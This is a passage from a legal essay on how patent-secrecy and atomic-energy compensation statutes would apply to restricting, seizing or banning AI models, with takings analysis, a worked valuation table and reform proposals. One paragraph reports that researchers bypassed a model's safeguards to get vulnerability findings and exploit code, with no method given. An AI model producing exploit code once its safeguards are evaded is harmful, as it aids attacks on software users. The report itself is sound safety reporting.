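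In *Hornback v. United States* (2010), the Federal Circuit held that section 183 does not cover government use of an invention after its patent issues. For that use, Judge Rader wrote, the owner must rely on section 1498, the general statute for suing the government over patent infringement. The Air Force had kept Alton Hornback's missile-guidance sensor secret for almost twelve years, until April 1999, and his patent issued in June 2000. Earlier litigation had barred his claims for use up to July 2000, so he sought payment for later use. Rader declined to follow the *Farrand* trial court, which had awarded compensation for use both before and after the patent issued. An inventor whose device the government uses in both periods may therefore need to bring a claim under each statute.

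### How many inventors were paid

The best available figures cover 1945 to 1979, when inventors filed 29 claims with the Defense Department and nine led to any payment. Maune takes these numbers from a 1980 House report. They leave out lawsuits and claims against other agencies, but still show less than one claim a year while thousands of secrecy orders were in force. Many of those orders covered government-funded work, whose owners had little to claim. Some private inventors may have decided that a claim was not worth the cost.

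Delay probably discouraged others. James Linick applied for a patent on steerable munitions in 2002 and came under a secrecy order six months later. He asked the Army for compensation and received no substantive answer for nearly three years. When he sued, government lawyers argued that he had not finished the administrative process. The court rejected this argument in 2011, reasoning that an agency cannot block a lawsuit by ignoring the claim, and gave the Army 60 days to respond. A year later, in *Linick v. USA* (Court of Federal Claims, 2012), the parties were still arguing over whether he could prove that the order had caused him actual damage. Another inventor, Stein, had sued after waiting nine months, and a court rejected his suit as premature.

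Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, a married couple, did receive money. They had designed a system that sprayed liquid from the back of an aircraft to defend it against heat-seeking missiles, and the government placed it under two secrecy orders. They sued in 2014 after five years of appeals, claiming violations of their free speech and property rights. The government lifted the orders and paid them $63,000. The court dismissed their constitutional claim because the orders were gone (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), which left open whether a secrecy order can be a taking. *Monsanto* offers limited help because it concerned harm from the government disclosing a trade secret, whereas a secrecy order forbids the owner to disclose one.

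### Proposals for reform

Maune proposes four changes. Agencies would pay the full amount they consider just, instead of 75 per cent of it. A board modelled on the Patent Compensation Board would use that board's standards, such as the invention's importance, to set a reasonable royalty without requiring proof of actual damages. Agencies would have two years to decide a claim. Patent owners would also recover all the patent term they lost to secrecy, without a five-year limit.

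The last proposal is out of date because a 1999 law gives applications filed since late May 2000 an extra day of patent term for each day that a secrecy order delays the patent, with no such limit. The extra time helps only if the technology still has buyers when the order ends. The two-year deadline is the easiest remaining proposal to defend, but the old Board would have struggled to meet it because its median case took more than three years.

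Replacing proof of damages with a royalty is harder to justify. In hearings on the 1951 bill, witnesses from the Patent Office and the Justice Department expected claimants to produce real evidence of loss. This was reasonable because most patents earn little, so a board that priced secret inventions by their apparent importance would pay many owners for profits they would never have made. Maune replies that the government cannot impose secrecy on an invention and then call it worthless. But an invention can be dangerous in an enemy's hands and still have no paying customers, as Constant's lack of a market suggests.

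A partial remedy would treat the costs an inventor has already paid separately from lost profits. Maune draws this distinction from earlier work by Gary Hausken, who noted that the cost of abandoning a project is much easier to prove than the loss of future sales. Maune would guarantee at least the filing fees and the lawyers' fees for preparing the application. An inventor in Constant's position would then recover at least those fees, but anyone seeking lost profits would still have to prove them. This guarantee would do little for an inventor with a valuable product and no sales record, who has the most to lose from secrecy.

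Congress has not taken up the proposals on partial payment, proof or deadlines. The U.S. Code's amendment notes to section 183, *Right to compensation*, list three changes since 1952. Two updated the name of the claims court, and the third deleted the words "of this title".

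## How far the two statutes fit AI models

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models that customers were already using. The AI developer Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both ran on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in cyber defence. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to both, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

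The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. The company trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Commerce let some American organisations back onto Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days.

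Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often sends such letters about chip shipments to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

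It is doubtful that either covers a ban on access by all foreigners. Under the export rules, giving a foreign national technology or source code inside the United States can count as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer and never sees the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that rivals can train a copycat model on enough of those answers, a technique called distillation. But the same rules exempt the machine-readable form of software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough work.

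A bipartisan group of House members wrote to Commerce to ask what evidence it had and whether it had followed the required interagency process (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The head of the export-control bureau told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic worked with the government instead of suing, according to the law firm HSF Kramer, and there is no public sign that it asked for compensation. It had good reason to cooperate. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says that Commerce withdrew the order in return for commitments on security and future releases, and reserved the right to impose it again.

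One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, a California company with software developers in Canada, did sue. It asked a court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Press accounts of the suit mention no claim for money. Legion relied partly on a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). If it sought compensation for that right, it would face much the same problem as Philips, whose licence to use Fermi's patent gave it no right to do what Congress had forbidden.

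Anthropic would probably have lost a takings claim too, because the order forbade a class of transactions and the government did not acquire the models or use them under it. That puts Anthropic closer to the owners of the closed gold mines, or to the importer that kept its rifles but lost its permits. Under *Darby*, doubts about the order's legality would not have barred the claim.

### What a developer owns

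A developer's chips and data centres are ordinary property, so the government would have to pay for them if it took them. The weights are harder to classify. Musser explains that copyright requires a human author, but a mathematical training process produces the weights. A patent can cover a specific invention but not an abstract idea, such as the description of a new model architecture. Most progress comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how. Trade-secret law is the only form of intellectual property that protects these and the weights they produce. Under *Monsanto*, the Takings Clause can protect trade secrets as property, so weights probably qualify while they stay secret.

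The patent provisions of both statutes do not cover most of what an AI developer owns. If Congress revoked an AI company's patents, the company would still have its weights and could run them. A secrecy order would rarely reach a company that relies on trade secrets, because such a company has good reason not to apply for a patent. Even if it did apply, its application would describe a method and not normally include the weights.

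Section 5 of the 1946 Act is easier to adapt. Congress could replace fissionable material with model weights above some level of capability, and production plants with data centres, and keep the duty to pay just compensation. The Act's royalty provision let the Atomic Energy Commission open a civilian patent to licensees for a reasonable fee. A similar rule for weights would let federal agencies run a model while the developer kept it. Awards would suit a researcher who reported a dangerous training method but had no property right in it.

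### The same $1 billion loss under three kinds of action

Suppose Congress had extended both statutes to model weights and an agency valued a developer's loss at $1 billion. The developer thinks the figure is too low and sues. The amounts below are invented, and the secrecy row assumes the agency makes the largest partial payment section 183 allows.

| Government action | Paid before the suit | Still owed if the court sets $1.6 billion | Still owed if the court sets $800 million |
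|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure on the 1946 terms | $500 million | $1.1 billion | $300 million |
| Secrecy on section 183 terms | $750 million | $850 million | $50 million |
| Ban on operating the model | Nothing | No claim under either statute | No claim under either statute |

The developer could have accepted the full $1 billion after a seizure, or received it in a secrecy settlement if the agency agreed. By suing, it risks getting $200 million less. Under a secrecy order, the agency could lawfully pay nothing before the suit, and the developer would have to prove actual damages in court, which would be hard for a model it had never been allowed to sell. Secrecy may therefore be less generous, compared with seizure, than the table suggests.

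A ban could cost the developer as much as a seizure, but neither statute provides for payment after a ban. The developer would have to sue under the Fifth Amendment, where *Mugler* and *Central Eureka* favour the government. An agency with a limited budget would therefore have a strong reason to ban a model, even if officials would learn more by seizing and studying it.

### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

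The 1946 Act was cheap partly because the government had already paid for most of the plants and materials through the Manhattan Project. Private investors have paid for most frontier AI, so a similar law would transfer far more private property, and the Patent Compensation Board's deduction for federally financed research would reduce compensation much less. The payments to Fermi's group and other nuclear inventors are therefore a poor guide to what seizing AI models would cost.

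Weights are also easy to copy. When the Commission took enriched uranium, the owner no longer had it, but an agency could copy a model's weights and leave the developer's business running. The developer's loss might then be closer to a licence fee than to the model's full value. To gain exclusive control, the agency would also have to make the developer delete its copies, and it could never be certain that none remained.

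Copying would also make government use harder to prove. An agency could run a copied model on a classified network and deny it, and the state secrets privilege might then defeat the developer's claim, as it defeated Clift's claim over his cipher device. Distillation would also complicate proof, because a contractor could have built a similar model from the original's public answers without access to the weights.

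A model's value depends on permission to run it. Suppose a buyer would pay $1 billion for a model the day before a ban and $20 million the day after. If Congress banned the model and then seized it, the compensation would depend almost entirely on which day the agency used to value it. Nuclear inventors had a similar problem after the 1946 Act closed their private market. An AI statute would need to specify a valuation date, preferably one before the first restriction.

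A model also loses value as rivals advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The Board's median case took three years and four months. Fermi's patent was still useful to reactor builders when his group settled in 1953, thirteen years after the patent was granted, but few AI models would hold their value nearly that long. Legion similarly argued in its complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact".

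Delay could reduce the award itself in a secrecy case. A court ruling three years later would know how soon competitors had matched the model, and might compensate the developer for only a few months of lost sales. The developer could reply that those months would have brought in customers and money for its next model, but courts have found this kind of loss too speculative.

### Copying the procedure without the prices

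Congress could answer many of these objections by borrowing the claims process from the older statutes and writing new rules for valuation. Musser recommends building such a process into AI regulation, arguing that it makes a court less likely to strike down the whole law or second-guess the arbitrator's figure. The tobacco law in *Philip Morris* gave companies no way to claim compensation, unlike the pesticide statute in *Monsanto*.

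Musser was writing about laws that force companies to disclose information, which AI developers have begun to challenge. In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a California law requiring developers to publish general information about their training data, arguing that the disclosures would take its trade secrets without payment. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any secret, and the company appealed. Musser's reasoning should apply at least as well to seizure, where the developer's constitutional claim is stronger.

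One possible basis for the prices is the 1946 Act's rule for uranium ore on public land, under which the government paid miners for their work plus a profit but not for the mineral itself. A comparable rule for AI might pay developers the cost of training plus a fixed return. At a 10 per cent return, the developer of a model that cost $300 million to train would receive $330 million, even if the model's market value was $1 billion. Congress could adopt this rule for a ban, where the developer probably has no right to compensation. It could not use the rule to cap what the government owes for a seizure, because the developer could still sue for just compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

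If Congress changed the property covered and the valuation method, little specific to nuclear law would remain, so pesticide arbitration would be about as good a starting point. Congress should probably leave out the 1946 rule that withheld half of the Commission's figure during a suit, because an AI company that needs cash to train its next model might settle for too little. Paying the agency's full figure at once, and having the court decide only whether the company is owed more, would reduce the pressure to settle.

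### Sanders's plan to take half of AI companies' stock

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the federal government take 50 per cent of the stock of major AI companies without paying for it, a transfer he calls a one-time tax. He argues that the companies built their models from humanity's "collective knowledge", including books, songs, computer code and research, mostly without permission or payment.

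Law professor Ilya Somin replies in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, that stock is private property and that calling its seizure a tax changes nothing. He adds that Sanders wants control of the companies as well as revenue, which makes the plan look less like taxation. Somin accepts that the line between a tax and a taking can be unclear, but his objection is strong here because a demand for a percentage of a company's shares is hard to distinguish from the demand for a percentage of the raisin crop in *Horne*.

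Like the federal-funding factor in the 1946 Act, Sanders's argument starts from the idea that an owner should receive less for something the public helped to create. But the Board asked whether federally financed research had contributed to a particular invention, and in *Hobbs* even work on a federal project did not count as such a contribution. A deduction for general human knowledge would be much broader, and Somin objects that it could justify confiscating almost any property.

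The two arguments also differ in who made the contribution. Federal money came from the Treasury, so paying an inventor less returned some of its value to the government. Writers and artists supplied much of the material that AI companies trained on, and giving stock to the government would not compensate them. Somin thinks they should sue for damages instead. The 1946 factor would support paying less for a model developed under a federal grant, but not taking half of a company without payment.

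### Proposals to make AI research or weights secret

Several researchers have looked to nuclear law for its secrecy rules rather than its payments. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call the Atomic Energy Act a ready precedent for classifying sensitive AI research, including research done outside government. They expect free speech to be the main obstacle, because courts presume that an order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional. To overcome that presumption, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights, which would make weights easier to restrict than research papers.

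Mark and Scher cover free speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, but not takings. The omission matters less for research papers than for weights, because if classifying a paper violates the First Amendment, the government cannot cure the violation by paying the researcher. Compensation becomes one of the main legal questions for weights if the First Amendment does not protect them. Mark and Scher also advise regulators to define what entitlement a developer has to build a model and when it begins. Those definitions would also affect compensation, because Monsanto's claim depended on what the law had promised when the company submitted its data.

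Nuclear secrecy law might already apply to some models. In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson suggest that weights could be born secret if they contain nuclear weapons information that the public could extract. The restriction would begin when training encoded the information, even if all of it came from public sources. They distinguish models whose weights anyone can download from models that a company hosts. A company can filter a hosted model's answers, so perhaps only the dangerous answers would be secret, but filtering is extremely difficult once users have the weights.

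A developer whose weights were born secret would have little chance of compensation. The Atomic Energy Act has no general compensation clause for Restricted Data, and the government could argue, as in *McCutchen*, that the developer never acquired a right to distribute the weights. A developer that had already published them would have an even weaker claim, since publication ends a trade secret. The strongest claim would come from a company that had kept its weights private and lost the use of an entire model because it contained a small amount of nuclear information. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and guidance, which would at least let such a company test for the problem before paying for a large training run.

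### Proposals to halt or block AI development

Scher and colleagues propose a much broader restriction, an agreement led by the United States and China to prevent the creation of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also restrict research that could lead to such systems. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

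American companies' claims would depend on which of these rules hurt them. The limit on training is a ban, so a developer that had to abandon a training run would probably receive nothing unless Congress chose to pay. Chip owners might have a stronger claim, because inspectors would have continuing physical access to their equipment. In *Loretto*, a case Somin cites against Sanders, the Supreme Court found a taking when New York required a building's owner to give up a small part of the roof for a cable box. Owners of existing models might gain, since the agreement would let people keep using current AI while preventing rivals from training anything much better.

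Congress has been considering a more limited measure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk from the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers could still run their models under these requirements, so a takings claim would most likely concern trade secrets they had to reveal.

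If Congress also passed a law letting an agency block dangerous models, developers would probably depend on that law for any compensation. Congress could, for example, refund training costs when a model had passed earlier government tests.
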